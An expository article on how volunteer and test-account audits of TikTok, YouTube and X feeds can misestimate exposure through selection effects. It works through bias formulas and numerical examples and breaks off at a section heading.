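# Selection effects in user-side audits of recommender feeds

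## How outsiders measure what a feed shows

A recommender feed is the ranked stream or list of items that a platform chooses for one user. Examples include TikTok's For You page, YouTube's homepage, the sidebar next to a YouTube video and the autoplay queue that follows it. Only the platform has the full record of what its feeds showed to whom, so researchers, journalists and campaigners run user-side audits, which record what particular accounts see without access to the company's internal data. Some auditors recruit volunteers who share what their own accounts receive. Others operate test accounts, also called sock puppets, that imitate users. Both methods capture only a selection of feeds, and that selection can make the platform look worse or better than it is for most people.

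Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran software-controlled TikTok accounts on emulated phones and counted how many of the videos in their feeds were about sports betting. A new account that skipped every video got three betting videos in 200, or 1.5%. Another account, running at the same time, searched for the topic and watched the first 25 results before opening the feed, and it got 89 in 200, or 44.5%. The search alone does not explain the gap, because this account also watched every betting video in its feed to the end and skipped the rest. What an account does after searching can matter a great deal. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, had 30 new TikTok accounts search for mental health terms on their first day. The topic then filled about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on it, 16–20% for those that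 gave every video the same few seconds, and 11–13% for those that avoided it.

An audit of a volunteer's feed would give a different result again, depending on the volunteer. Someone who bets every weekend has a different feed from someone who watches baking. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) found in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* that a small minority of their 1,181 American participants watched most of the extremist channel content viewed on YouTube. On a topic like that, an auditor would find almost nothing in most volunteers' accounts and a lot in a few.

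### How a feed turns behaviour into recommendations

TikTok describes its For You feed as a sequence of steps. The system retrieves a large pool of videos that have passed moderation. Models then estimate how likely the user is to like, share, finish or skip each one. The system combines these estimates into a score and sorts the videos by it. A similarity check replaces videos that are too alike, such as those that use the same sound. Other rules apply along the way, including one that keeps videos by under-16s out of the feed.

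X has published part of its code, so outsiders can follow the same sequence there in more detail. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the For You timeline starts from some 1,700 candidate posts. The default model predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each, and the base score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Here each p is the probability that this viewer will take a certain action on the post, such as liking, replying to or reposting it, and each w is the weight X gives that action. X then applies multipliers to the score. With the default settings in the code, a reply from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score.

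The system uses a user's past behaviour both to pick candidates and to estimate the probabilities. YouTube lists watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes and dislikes among its main signals, and its homepage relies chiefly on watch history. TikTok (2023) says that it gives more weight to a strong sign of interest, such as finishing a long video, than to a weak one, such as viewer and creator living in the same country. TikTok's leaflet *Control your scroll* also lists the topics a user has searched for. The system uses other people's behaviour too. If someone else engaged with two videos that a user also engaged with, it may predict that the user will like a third video that person watched. Followed accounts seem to make up a modest part of TikTok viewing. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), a median of about 10%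 of the videos that participants watched came from accounts they followed, and the share held steady as they followed more accounts.

Platforms differ in what they show a user with no history. TikTok starts people who pick no interests on a general feed of popular videos. If someone has watch history turned off and no significant earlier history, YouTube's homepage shows a search bar and a menu but no recommendations.

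Kaplan and colleagues tested how much viewing history matters by copying one account's record of watched and skipped videos onto four new accounts. All four then got cooking videos at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the original's and far above the rate for accounts with no history.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this dependence by treating the recommender as an unknown function 𝒜(S, H). S is the set of traits the platform can see or infer, such as age or location, and H is everything the account has been shown so far and how it responded. The function returns a probability distribution over items. The account receives a draw from that distribution, and the user's reaction is added to H before the next draw. An auditor therefore has no single output to inspect, and has to supply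 an S and an H and observe a sample of what they produce.

Other factors also affect what a feed shows. Part of a feed is exploration, in which the system tries out topics the user has shown no interest in. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 30–50% of the first thousand videos on TikTok followed from the user's interests. This range is rough because the method infers interest from links such as a hashtag shared with a video the user liked earlier. A platform also runs several recommenders. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) points out that YouTube's homepage, search, autoplay, sidebar and Shorts are separate products with their own teams and objectives. These recommenders also change over time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found poor reproducibility and results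 that soon went out of date.

Outsiders have to look at feeds to find out what people see, because published code isn't enough to tell. X's release, for example, contains neither the ranking model nor the working weights. All 30 weights in the code default to zero, and X sets the real values at runtime, where they can differ between experiment groups. Bekavac and Mayer could establish from the code which mechanisms exist, but often not how strongly they act.

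### Four ways of looking in

**Donated export files.** In a data donation, users give researchers their own platform records. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their data, and Vombatkere and colleagues' real-user data came from 347 TikTok users who donated theirs. These files list what each account watched, liked, searched for and followed, and together they covered 9.2 million views of 4.9 million videos. Volunteers created this history through ordinary use and in response to earlier recommendations. Researchers influence only who is recruited, and they get an opt-in sample, in which people choose to take part and each person's chance of being selected is unknown. Researchers also receive the exports some time after the viewing, and in this study they could not get descriptions for about 0.8 million of the videos because the videos had been deleted or the accounts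 made private.

**Browser extensions.** An extension records pages as the volunteer loads them. Chen and colleagues used one that saved a snapshot of each YouTube video page, typically with 20 recommendations, including those the participant ignored. The viewing history behind the recommendations is the volunteer's own, but the auditor may see little of it because most of it can predate the installation. A desktop Chrome or Firefox extension also misses what the volunteer watches in a phone app.

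**Test accounts.** The researcher chooses a test account's history by seeding it, which means giving it a set of searches, views or likes before recording its recommendations. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, had each account watch 40 popular videos promoting a conspiracy theory, for up to half an hour each, and then 40 videos debunking it. Every account had the same birth date, no stated gender and a location in Virginia. This control lets the researchers compare the same account's recommendations before and after it watches the videos, but perhaps no real user has such a history. An account seeded by searching for a topic and watching the results, like the betting account above, has a search-seeded history. In newer designs, the researcher chooses a written persona instead of a list of videos, and a language model uses the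 persona to decide how the account reacts to posts. Test accounts can record a feed as it is delivered, including posts that are later deleted. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes this as an advantage over donation and delayed scraping.

**Scraping without an account** means using software to collect the pages that a logged-out visitor would get. In principle, the visitor has no history, so the platform shows its defaults for that location and language. But a scraper that never clears its storage may build up a history by accident. For *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026), researchers had logged-out browsers watch a sports video on YouTube, and the site stored identifiers that it could use to recognise the browsers later.

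### What the figure is meant to be

Each of these methods yields a percentage, but what that percentage estimates depends on the target quantity, the exact figure that an audit is meant to estimate. The question "How much sports betting does TikTok show?" is too vague to define a target quantity. "The average share of sports-betting videos in the For You feeds of American users aged 18 to 24 in May 2026" is nearly specific enough, but it leaves open whether to count every user once (a per-user average) or every item shown once (a per-impression average, which gives heavy users more weight).

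Audits often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

One account is enough to prove that a feed can show something. The betting account proves that TikTok's feed can become nearly half sports betting for someone who behaves that way. A negative result proves much less, because no auditor can try every possible history.

Measuring what a feed shows most people requires accounts whose histories resemble those of the user population. Using many accounts does not make them representative. Meßmer and Degeling warn that even the 100,000 test accounts in a YouTube audit by Haroon and colleagues, each trained on 100 videos from an assigned political position, might not represent actual users.

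*What does the algorithm cause, beyond users' own choices?* The auditor has to compare what someone got with what the same person, behaving the same way, would have got under a different system. Twitter could do this from the inside by keeping a control group off its algorithmic timeline. Outsiders can sometimes answer a narrower version. Morosini and colleagues define one as

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

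Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, π is a fixed rule for how the account behaves, and s₁ and s₀ are two profiles, say with stated ages of 55 and 25. Because π is the same for both profiles, the difference in Y reflects the platform's response to the stated age. Comparing a real 55-year-old with a real 25-year-old would also include the effects of differences in what they click on.

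The gap between 1.5% and 44.5% is a different kind of causal result. It measures how strongly the feed responds to a user who asks for a topic and keeps watching it. The regulator can't use it to estimate how much betting content reaches people who never asked for it.

Findings of little harm can be misread in the same way. In Chen and colleagues' study, only 3% of participants who did not already subscribe to alternative or extremist channels watched a video from one after a recommendation. This figure reflects what most people encountered on YouTube in browsers in the second half of 2020. It does not rule out that the recommender could lead a particular person further, and the researchers call their count of such cases a lower bound. The amount of exposure also does not establish harm. Meßmer and Degeling distinguish the spread of content, such as videos about depression, from its effect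 on the people who see it, which requires psychological or social research to assess.

### Recommended and watched

The 3% figure counts people who were offered a video and then played it. Many audits measure only recommendations or only views, and neither can substitute for the other. A YouTube page may offer 20 videos of which the viewer opens one or none, so a count of recommendations includes many videos that the viewer never watched. People also reach videos without the recommender. YouTube has attributed 70% of watch time to its recommendations, which leaves 30% for other routes, and Chen and colleagues found that viewers of extremist channels were often already subscribed to them or followed links from other sites. A viewing history full of such videos may therefore be weak evidence about the algorithm.

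On TikTok, the gap between what is recommended and what is watched is narrower because recommended videos play automatically. Auditors therefore need a minimum duration for counting a video as watched. Even the accounts that Kaplan and colleagues set to skip everything played each video for 0.2 to 2 seconds.

Search results are another separate case, because the user has asked for them. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), a language model classified fewer than 10% of the videos as harmful for most accounts that only scrolled, compared with about 28% of the results for harm-related searches. Pooling the two would not give an accurate rate for either.

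### Which feeds get studied

Selection also happens in the choice of what to audit. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2025) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms, published up to the end of 2024, in *WEIRD Audits?*. The table gives some of their counts, and its platform column lists only some of the platforms. One audit can cover several platforms, countries or languages.

| Platform | Audits | Country | Audits | Language | Audits |
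|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 67 | United States | 100 | English | 132 |
| YouTube | 31 | Germany | 24 | German | 15 |
| Twitter (X) | 14 | United Kingdom | 10 | Russian | 9 |
| Facebook | 13 | France | 8 | French | 7 |
| TikTok | 5 | Russia | 7 | Chinese, Spanish, Italian | 5 each |

The most common audit method was scraping without modelling a particular user (87 papers), followed by scraping that modelled one (48) and crowdsourcing from real users (32). Only one study read source code, which came from open-source news apps. Seventy-eight studies audited search engines and other search functions, and 55 audited recommendations. Only two audits included Instagram, and none examined content in Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers.

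The reviewers searched one database, in English, and their count stops before the TikTok audits of 2025 and 2026 described above, so TikTok's share has probably grown. The skew towards American and English-language feeds is harder to dismiss. Urman and colleagues note that the same algorithm gives different results in another country or language because the available content differs. Researchers have begun to audit feeds elsewhere. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) ran YouTube test accounts on machines in Kyrgyzstan, with the browser language set to Kyrgyz, and recorded the homepage, search results, autoplay and sidebar separately.

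## How selection moves the measured figure

Even an audit limited to one platform, one country and one topic can be far off about how much of the topic the average feed contains, because the feeds it samples may contain more or less of it than other feeds do. A short formula gives the size of this error, whether the audit uses volunteers or test accounts.

### The bias of an opt-in average

The auditor wants to know a topic's share of the feed, averaged over users. Yₖ is the topic's share of user k's feed, and pₖ is the probability that user k completes every step of joining the audit, from hearing about the study to handing over the data. The auditor learns Yₖ only for the users who join, and does not know pₖ for anyone.

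The target is Ȳ, the plain average of Y over all users. People with a high p turn up in the sample more often, so the volunteers' average comes out close to a weighted average in which each user counts in proportion to p:

expected sample average ≈ Σ pₖYₖ / Σ pₖ

Here Σ means the sum over all users. Dividing both sums by the number of users gives the mean of p × Y over the mean of p. Subtracting Ȳ leaves the bias:

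bias ≈ (mean of pY − p̄ × Ȳ) / p̄ = Cov(p, Y) / p̄

The denominator, p̄, is the average chance of taking part. Cov(p, Y) is the covariance between a user's chance of taking part and the outcome. It is calculated by multiplying each user's difference from the average p by their difference from the average Y, then averaging the products. The covariance is positive if people who see more of the topic are more likely to join, and negative if they are less likely to. If joining is unrelated to how much of the topic people see, the covariance is zero and the sample average has no bias, however few people join.

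Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, applied this formula to online surveys that anyone can fill in. He also split the covariance into its parts:

bias ≈ R × Sₚ × S_Y / p̄

R is the correlation between p and Y, and Sₚ and S_Y are their standard deviations across users. A low participation rate does not create bias by itself. If everyone becomes half as likely to join, Sₚ and p̄ both halve and the bias stays the same. But a lower rate raises the maximum possible bias, which Bethlehem gives as S_Y × √(1/p̄ − 1). That maximum is 0.65 standard deviations for a typical Statistics Netherlands survey, with a random sample and a 70% response rate, and 8.61 for a Dutch web survey that 170,000 volunteers, out of some 12.8 million adults, completed in 2006.

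On a hypothetical platform, 10% of users have searched for a certain topic. It makes up 20% of their feeds and 1% of other users' feeds. The true per-user average is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%.

An auditor now asks for volunteers, and 3% of the searchers join but only 1% of everyone else. The average chance of taking part is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.2%. Searchers make up a quarter of the volunteers (0.3 out of 1.2), so the sample average is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 1% = 5.75%, about twice the true figure of 2.9%. The formula gives the same gap. With Y in percentage points, the mean of pY is 0.1 × 0.03 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.069, and p̄ × Ȳ is 0.012 × 2.9 = 0.0348. The covariance is the difference, 0.0342, and dividing it by 0.012 gives a bias of 2.85 points.

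Searchers might instead be shy about the topic and join at 0.5%. They would then be about 5% of the volunteers, and the audit would report 2.0%, almost a third too low. The auditor can't tell from the volunteers' feeds alone which of these has happened, which is one reason researchers measure who agrees to take part.

### Why more volunteers do not help

The bias in this example depends only on the ratio between the two joining rates. If a bigger campaign got 30% of searchers and 10% of the others to join, searchers would still be a quarter of the sample. Even if every searcher joined, along with a third of the others, the audit would cover 40% of all users and still report 5.75%.

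Adding volunteers narrows the error bars but doesn't remove the selection bias. With 25 volunteers, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 9.0%, which includes the true figure of 2.9%. With 100 it runs from 4.1% to 7.4%, and with 10,000 from 5.6% to 5.9%, both of which exclude the true figure.

We can compare the volunteers with a random sample by mean squared error, which is the variance of an estimate plus the square of its bias. The standard deviation between users is √(0.1 × 0.9) × 19 = 5.7 points, so a random sample of m users has a mean squared error of 5.7²/m. The volunteers' bias of 2.85 points is half of 5.7, so its square is 5.7²/4. Their mean squared error therefore never falls below that of four randomly chosen users, however many volunteers join at these relative rates. Four users are a very poor sample, because about two times in three they would include no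 searcher and the estimate would be 1%.

Something like this happened in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with official records of first doses. The largest, which recruited through Facebook and got about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high in May 2021. They calculated that a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been as accurate in April. A panel from the polling firm Ipsos, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by 4.2 points with about 1,000 responses per wave. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, against 14% for one with 2,700.

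Selection causes little error when a sample includes nearly the whole population, because hardly anyone is left out. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) grants that a 99% sample would have almost no error even if the selection were somewhat biased, but warns against applying that intuition to data that are merely big. No volunteer audit comes close to covering 99% of a platform's users.

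### Meng's identity

Bethlehem's formula is about chances of joining, before anyone has joined. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out the error of a sample already in hand. Each member of the population gets an R of 1 if the sample includes them and 0 if it doesn't. Then

sample average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, and ρ is the correlation between R and the outcome. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation.

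The derivation is the same as before, with R in place of p. The error is Cov(R, Y) divided by the mean of R, which is f. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ. Dividing by f gives the identity, which is exact and holds however people came to be in the sample, provided the recorded values are correct. Meng credits the underlying algebra to Hartley and Ross's 1954 work on ratio estimates.

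On the made-up platform, f is 0.012, the square root of (1 − f)/f is about 9.07, and σ is 5.7, so a correlation ρ of only about 0.055 produces an error of 2.85 points. Real audits include a far smaller fraction of users, so an even weaker correlation can produce the same error. With 100 volunteers from a platform of 100 million users, the square root is about 1,000, and with the same σ, a ρ of 0.0005 is enough to produce an error of 2.85 points.

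Random sampling keeps ρ to around 1/√N, where N is the population size. For 100 million users that is 0.0001, so a correlation of 0.0005, though negligible in most other settings, is about five times as large. Volunteering does not limit ρ in this way. Meng shows that the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, equals ρ × √(N − 1). If ρ stays fixed, this relative error grows with the population, a result he named the Law of Large Populations.

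Setting the mean squared error equal to that of a random sample gives an effective sample size of at most about

f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ²

which is 4 for the made-up platform. Survey reports often print another number under the same name, following the statistician Leslie Kish, which only measures how much precision is lost through uneven weights. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, it leaves out whatever selection bias remains.

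Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters in a large survey of the 2016 American election. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people would be as informative as those from about 400 people chosen at random. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the calculation for 2024 with the survey's unweighted answers. The effective sample size was 19 for the 4,222 respondents in Texas and 17 for the 88 in Wyoming.

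An auditor cannot do the same calculation for a feed. Everyone in the sample has an R of 1, so the sample provides no direct information about how R varies with the outcome. Meng and Chooi could calculate ρ because the votes had been counted. For most topics, only the platform could count what all its users saw.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey, defended it in *Big data, big problems*. Their main objection was that the identity measures only how well a sample estimates a population average, while they had designed the survey to spot changes and compare places. They calculated that ranking the 50 states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people on 27 March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

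This matters because many audits are meant to detect whether a feed has changed. If the topic's share doubled in every feed on the made-up platform, the volunteers' average would also double, from 5.75% to 11.5%, and the auditor would get the proportional change right even though the starting figure was wrong. But a shift in the mix of volunteers can look like a change in the feeds. If searchers were keen to join the first round but reluctant to join the second, the audit would show a fall from 5.75% to 2.0% although no feed had changed. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in May, so the survey overstated how fast vaccination was rising.

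### Averages over users and averages over videos

The averages so far count every user equally. A per-impression average weights each user by the number of items they see. If searchers on the made-up platform each see three times as many items as other users, they account for 25% of impressions despite being 10% of users. The per-impression average is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 1% = 5.75%.

This matches the figure from the keen volunteers, because watching three times as much has the same effect on the weights as being three times as likely to join. In general, the gap between the two averages is Cov(v, Y) / v̄, where v is the number of items a user sees. This is the bias formula with viewing in place of participation. The 5.75% figure is correct as the topic's share of all videos shown on the platform, but wrong by a factor of two as its share of the average user's feed.

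The figures match only because searchers' factors for viewing and joining both happen to be three, so an auditor can't count on a match. If the auditor pooled all the videos these volunteers saw instead of averaging person by person, searchers would get extra weight for watching more as well as for being more likely to join. They would then supply half the videos, and the audit would report 10.5%, which is too high for either question.

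Platforms' own figures tend to be per-impression averages. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures content that breaks its rules:

prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Cⱼ is the number of times users saw item j that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if not. Pinterest avoids the volunteer problem because it draws a random sample from its own viewing logs and knows the odds of selection. It keeps the resulting levels confidential for sensitive policies. If a platform published such a figure and an outside audit reported a per-user average, the two could differ by half and both be correct.

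Neither average shows how exposure varies between people. On the made-up platform, the topic makes up either 1% or 20% of each person's feed, and nobody sees 2.9%. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) makes this point about Twitter, where most people read mainly in one language. Assuming 200 tweets a day in chronological order, it estimates that a reader of Portuguese or Indonesian would see a hateful tweet about every five days and a reader of French or Turkish more than one a day, so the average over all languages describes neither group. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) adds that view counts don't reflect who is looking, and some people are more vulnerable to a given kind of post than others.

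A third figure, the share of users who see something at least once, can be far larger than either average. Someone who watches 100 videos a day, each with a 1% chance of being on the topic, has a 63% chance of seeing at least one on it. If everyone on the made-up platform watched 100 videos a day, about two thirds of users would see the topic on a given day, although it makes up only 2.9% of the average feed. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) describes a leaked Facebook study in which more than 70% of users reported seeing content they wanted to see less of. That could be true even if such content made up a small share of impressions.

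### Test accounts as a choice of histories

A test account doesn't volunteer, but its owner decides what it has watched, and that decision does the work that joining rates do for volunteers. Let m(h) be the topic's expected share of the feed for an account with history h. The true per-user average is

Σ w(h) × m(h)

where w(h) is the fraction of real users with that history. The auditor measures

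Σ q(h) × m(h)

where q(h) is the fraction of test accounts that the auditor gave it. An audit with test accounts averages the feed's response over the histories the auditor chose, and the result equals the population's average only if q matches w or the differences happen to cancel.

On the made-up platform there are only two kinds of history. If searching gives a test account a searcher's feed, and an unseeded account gets what non-searchers get, all the audits described so far fall on one line:

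| Whose feeds the audit averages | Searchers' share of the audit | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| Unseeded test accounts | 0% | 1% |
| Volunteers, with searchers half as likely to join | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| A random sample of users (on average) | 10% | 2.9% |
| Volunteers, with searchers three times as likely to join | 25% | 5.75% |
| Test accounts, half of them seeded by search | 50% | 10.5% |
| Test accounts, all seeded by search | 100% | 20% |

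The 1% and the 20% are both correct measurements of m(h), but an auditor who reports either figure as what the platform shows its users makes the same kind of mistake. Running more accounts with the same history measures m(h) more precisely for that history but doesn't address the weights.

Betting content made up 1.5% of the feed on one of Kaplan and colleagues' two TikTok accounts and 44.5% on the other, so the average across users can depend heavily on q. If one user in a hundred behaved like the second account and everyone else like the first, the average would be 1.9%. If one in ten did, it would be 5.8%. The two accounts provide no evidence of which average is closer to the true one, and most real users probably resemble neither account.

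Correct weights would not solve that last problem. Someone who searches for betting once, after two years of watching football and cookery, has a different history from an account that searches on its first day and watches 25 results in a row. Both are "searchers", but m(h) may differ between them. Some platforms may also detect test accounts and treat them differently, as Meßmer and Degeling point out. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, slightly different topics of interest, or a change in which actions the accounts performed and how often, could alter the findings.

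### When a bad feed is the reason for joining

In the worked example, joining depended on whether people had searched for the topic. An auditor who knew that 10% of all users were searchers could give less weight to each searcher among the volunteers and recover the 2.9% figure. This works because the searchers who joined have the same feeds, on average, as the searchers who didn't.

Adjusting for known traits stops working when people join an audit because of the feed itself. A newspaper that asks readers to send in feeds that alarmed them will hear mostly from readers with alarming feeds. Statisticians call this nonignorable selection. In the notation of *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024), the chance of participating is pr(R = 1 | x, y), which depends on the outcome y as well as the known traits x.

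In a variation of the example, half the searchers see the topic in 30% of their feed and half in 10%, so their average is still 20%. Those with 30% are upset and join at a rate of 5%, while those with 10% join at 1%. Searchers as a whole still join at 3% and make up a quarter of the volunteers, but those who join now average 26.7%, and the audit's figure is 7.4%. Weighting the searchers back down to 10% of the sample lowers the figure to 3.6%, which is closer to the true 2.9% but still too high. The weighting corrects the share of searchers in the sample, but the auditor cannot see that searchers with more of the topic in their feeds were more likely to join.

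Selection on the outcome can also push a figure down. *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation* (Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues, 2020) lists the places where donors drop out. Some people decline the invitation. Others give up while requesting the file, which took Instagram several hours to several days to prepare. In the proposed procedure, donors then review the extracted data before deciding whether to share it. Boeschoten and colleagues warn that refusals at this stage may be related to the topic under study. Someone whose file is full of gambling or self-harm videos has a reason to stop there. Donors can also delete parts of the record. The review step is there for informed consent, so researchers can't simply remove it to get a better sample.

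Organised groups can also skew the results of an open call. Bethlehem describes a Dutch book prize in 2005 that let anyone vote online. Over 90,000 people did, and 72% chose a new Bible translation that was not on the shortlist, after Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper campaigned for it. An audit that recruits through a campaign against a platform, or through the platform's admirers, runs the same risk.

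### Randomising among volunteers

Some audits test the effect of a change to the feed, for instance by switching off personalisation for a random half of the volunteers. Random assignment gives the two halves roughly the same mix of eager and reluctant people, and of searchers and non-searchers. Any later difference between the halves, beyond what chance would produce, therefore comes from the change. The comparison is fair even if the volunteers are very unlike other users.

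Whether the result holds for other users is a separate matter. Write τₖ for the effect of the change on user k. The volunteers' average effect differs from the whole population's by approximately

Cov(p, τ) / p̄

which is the formula for the opt-in average with the effect in place of the outcome. If the change removes half a point of the topic from every feed, τ is the same for everyone, the covariance is zero, and even a very lopsided group of volunteers gives the right answer. This can be so when their average exposure is badly off.

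Suppose that switching off personalisation on the made-up platform leaves the topic at 1% of every feed. The topic's share falls by 19 percentage points for searchers and stays the same for everyone else, so the average drop over all users is 1.9 points. An experiment on the keen volunteers, a quarter of whom are searchers, would show a drop of 4.75 points, and one on the shy volunteers would show a drop of 1.0. Both experiments would correctly measure the effect on their own participants.

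*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that reduced some users' exposure to toxic posts on a social media platform, called TipTop in the paper. The percentage reduction was largest for users who had seen the most toxic posts beforehand. An audit of the same change would overstate its average effect if these users were more likely than others to volunteer, and understate it if they were less likely.

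Researchers who evaluate public programmes have met this problem with schools and districts. In *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively*, Bell, Orr and colleagues (2012) warn that hand-picking the places to study can substantially bias the estimated effect. As a benchmark, they used data on an American reading programme from every school district in 15 states. In *Using the Results from Rigorous Multisite Evaluations to Inform Local Policy Decisions*, Orr, Olsen and colleagues (2019) point out that an estimate can be unbiased for the places studied and still mislead officials elsewhere.

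Randomisation also keeps the two halves comparable only while people in both stay in the study. If the half with personalisation switched off gets bored and its heaviest users leave first, the two halves no longer contain the same kinds of people.

Test accounts avoid that difficulty and allow comparisons that volunteers don't, since a researcher can't give a person a different age or past. Morosini and colleagues fix their personas in advance from survey data and compare each one under two profiles. They argue that any bias in the language model behind the persona cancels because it is present on both sides. This holds if the bias adds the same amount to both. But suppose the model lingers on toxic posts longer than people do, and the platform responds more strongly to lingering by a 25-year-old than by a 55-year-old. The measured age gap would then partly reflect the model's behavior, and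 it could be wider or narrower than the gap between two real people who scroll past those posts.

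## Who agrees to share a feed and who stays in the study

A user's chance of ending up in a volunteer audit is the product of the chances of seeing the call, agreeing to take part, getting the data to the researchers and, in longer studies, staying. *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data* (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) reports the losses among 1,092 German Facebook users who had just completed an online survey in December 2021. Of these, 913 (84%) went on to an extra task before knowing what it was. When they learned that it meant donating Facebook data, 725 (79%) said they were willing. The researchers received files they could match to a survey respondent from 345 people, or 48% of those willing and 32% of the original 1,092.

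Differences between people also multiply across the steps. If people who see a lot of a topic were 1.5 times as likely as others to agree, and 1.5 times as likely to finish once they had agreed, they would be 2.25 times as likely to end up in the sample. If they were more likely to agree but less likely to finish, the two differences could cancel. The overall participation rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so researchers have to look at who drops out at each step.

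### Who answers a call

Keusch and colleagues sent their request to members of an online panel, so they knew how many people had received it. With a public call, that number is unknown. Two calls for TikTok data from the autumn of 2026 are likely to attract quite different people, but this is an inference from their wording, since neither team could observe the people who read the call and did not respond.

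On 3 November, Guinaudeau, Guinaudeau and Subtil (2026) asked TikTok users to donate their watch histories through a University of Zurich platform. France had just seen two waves of protest, the first led by high-school students. Their web page, *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France*, has a donation button near the top. Further down are the team's findings from 964,000 public videos, for instance that images of violence made up 14% of views, and then the details of what donors would share.

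People who remember a feed full of street clashes have an obvious reason to respond, while those who saw only cooking videos that month may think they have nothing to offer. The researchers need both groups to work out what TikTok showed its users. If people reason like this, the donated feeds will contain more protest footage than the average French feed did. The findings on the page could counteract this, because readers who have just learned that calls for violence were rare may feel less urgency about donating.

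The rules also require donors to be at least 18, which excludes most of the high-school students who began the first wave. The platform doesn't collect searches, so the researchers will get a list of the videos each donor saw, with dates, but no record of which donors searched for protest videos.

The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Was sehen Berliner:innen vor der Wahl auf TikTok* (2026) ("What are Berliners seeing on TikTok before the election?") is a press release of 8 September, twelve days before Berlin's state election. It invites people to donate TikTok data to a project called "Dein Feed, Deine Wahl" ("Your feed, your choice", though *Wahl* also means "election"). It explains why feeds matter for democracy, compares the parties' view counts and offers donors a personal analysis of their feed. Unlike the French call, it doesn't mention violence or any other harm, so people with alarming feeds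 have less reason to donate. But it probably attracts people who follow politics, whose feeds probably contain more political videos than other Berliners' feeds.

Who takes part also depends on where people hear of the call for donations. More than 900 TikTok users donated in the project's 2025 round. According to RESET's *Data Donation*, the round involved journalists from the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the newspaper Stuttgarter Zeitung. If those outlets publicised it, their audiences were more likely than other TikTok users to hear about it.

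In 2026 the institute also planned a stand at a democracy festival in Berlin where visitors could donate their data on the spot. In-person help may keep people who would otherwise drop out. *Anything you would like to share* (2024) describes high and non-random drop-out when researchers asked for browsing and YouTube histories in a survey, and suggests that a field setting with guidance could ease the main barriers. However, the Berlin stand would offer this help only to people who attend a democracy festival.

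Keusch and colleagues tested a smaller change in wording in an experiment. They told a random half of their participants that the donation would make their survey answers more valuable, and the other half that the answers would be less valuable without it. The wording made no difference to willingness to donate or to success in donating. However, all the participants had already accepted an extra task, and the topic was the same for both halves. A Swiss survey that they cite is more relevant, and it found that people were more willing to donate when they saw the purpose as relevant. But that donation was hypothetical, and hypothetical answers predict behaviour poorly. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) reports a study that asked people about hypothetical donations and invited the same people to make a real one nine months later. Stated willingness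 and actual donation had a correlation of 0.28, so willingness accounted for only about 8% of the variation in who donated.

Rewards have been easier to test with real decisions. In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users*, Berke, Mahari and colleagues (2024) asked 6,325 people for their purchase histories. Bonuses of up to 50 cents raised the sharing rate, as did showing people their own data before they decided. The personal feed analysis in Berlin may also encourage sharing, though participants receive it only after donating. Some users are probably more curious about their own feeds than others.

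### Willing, and able to finish

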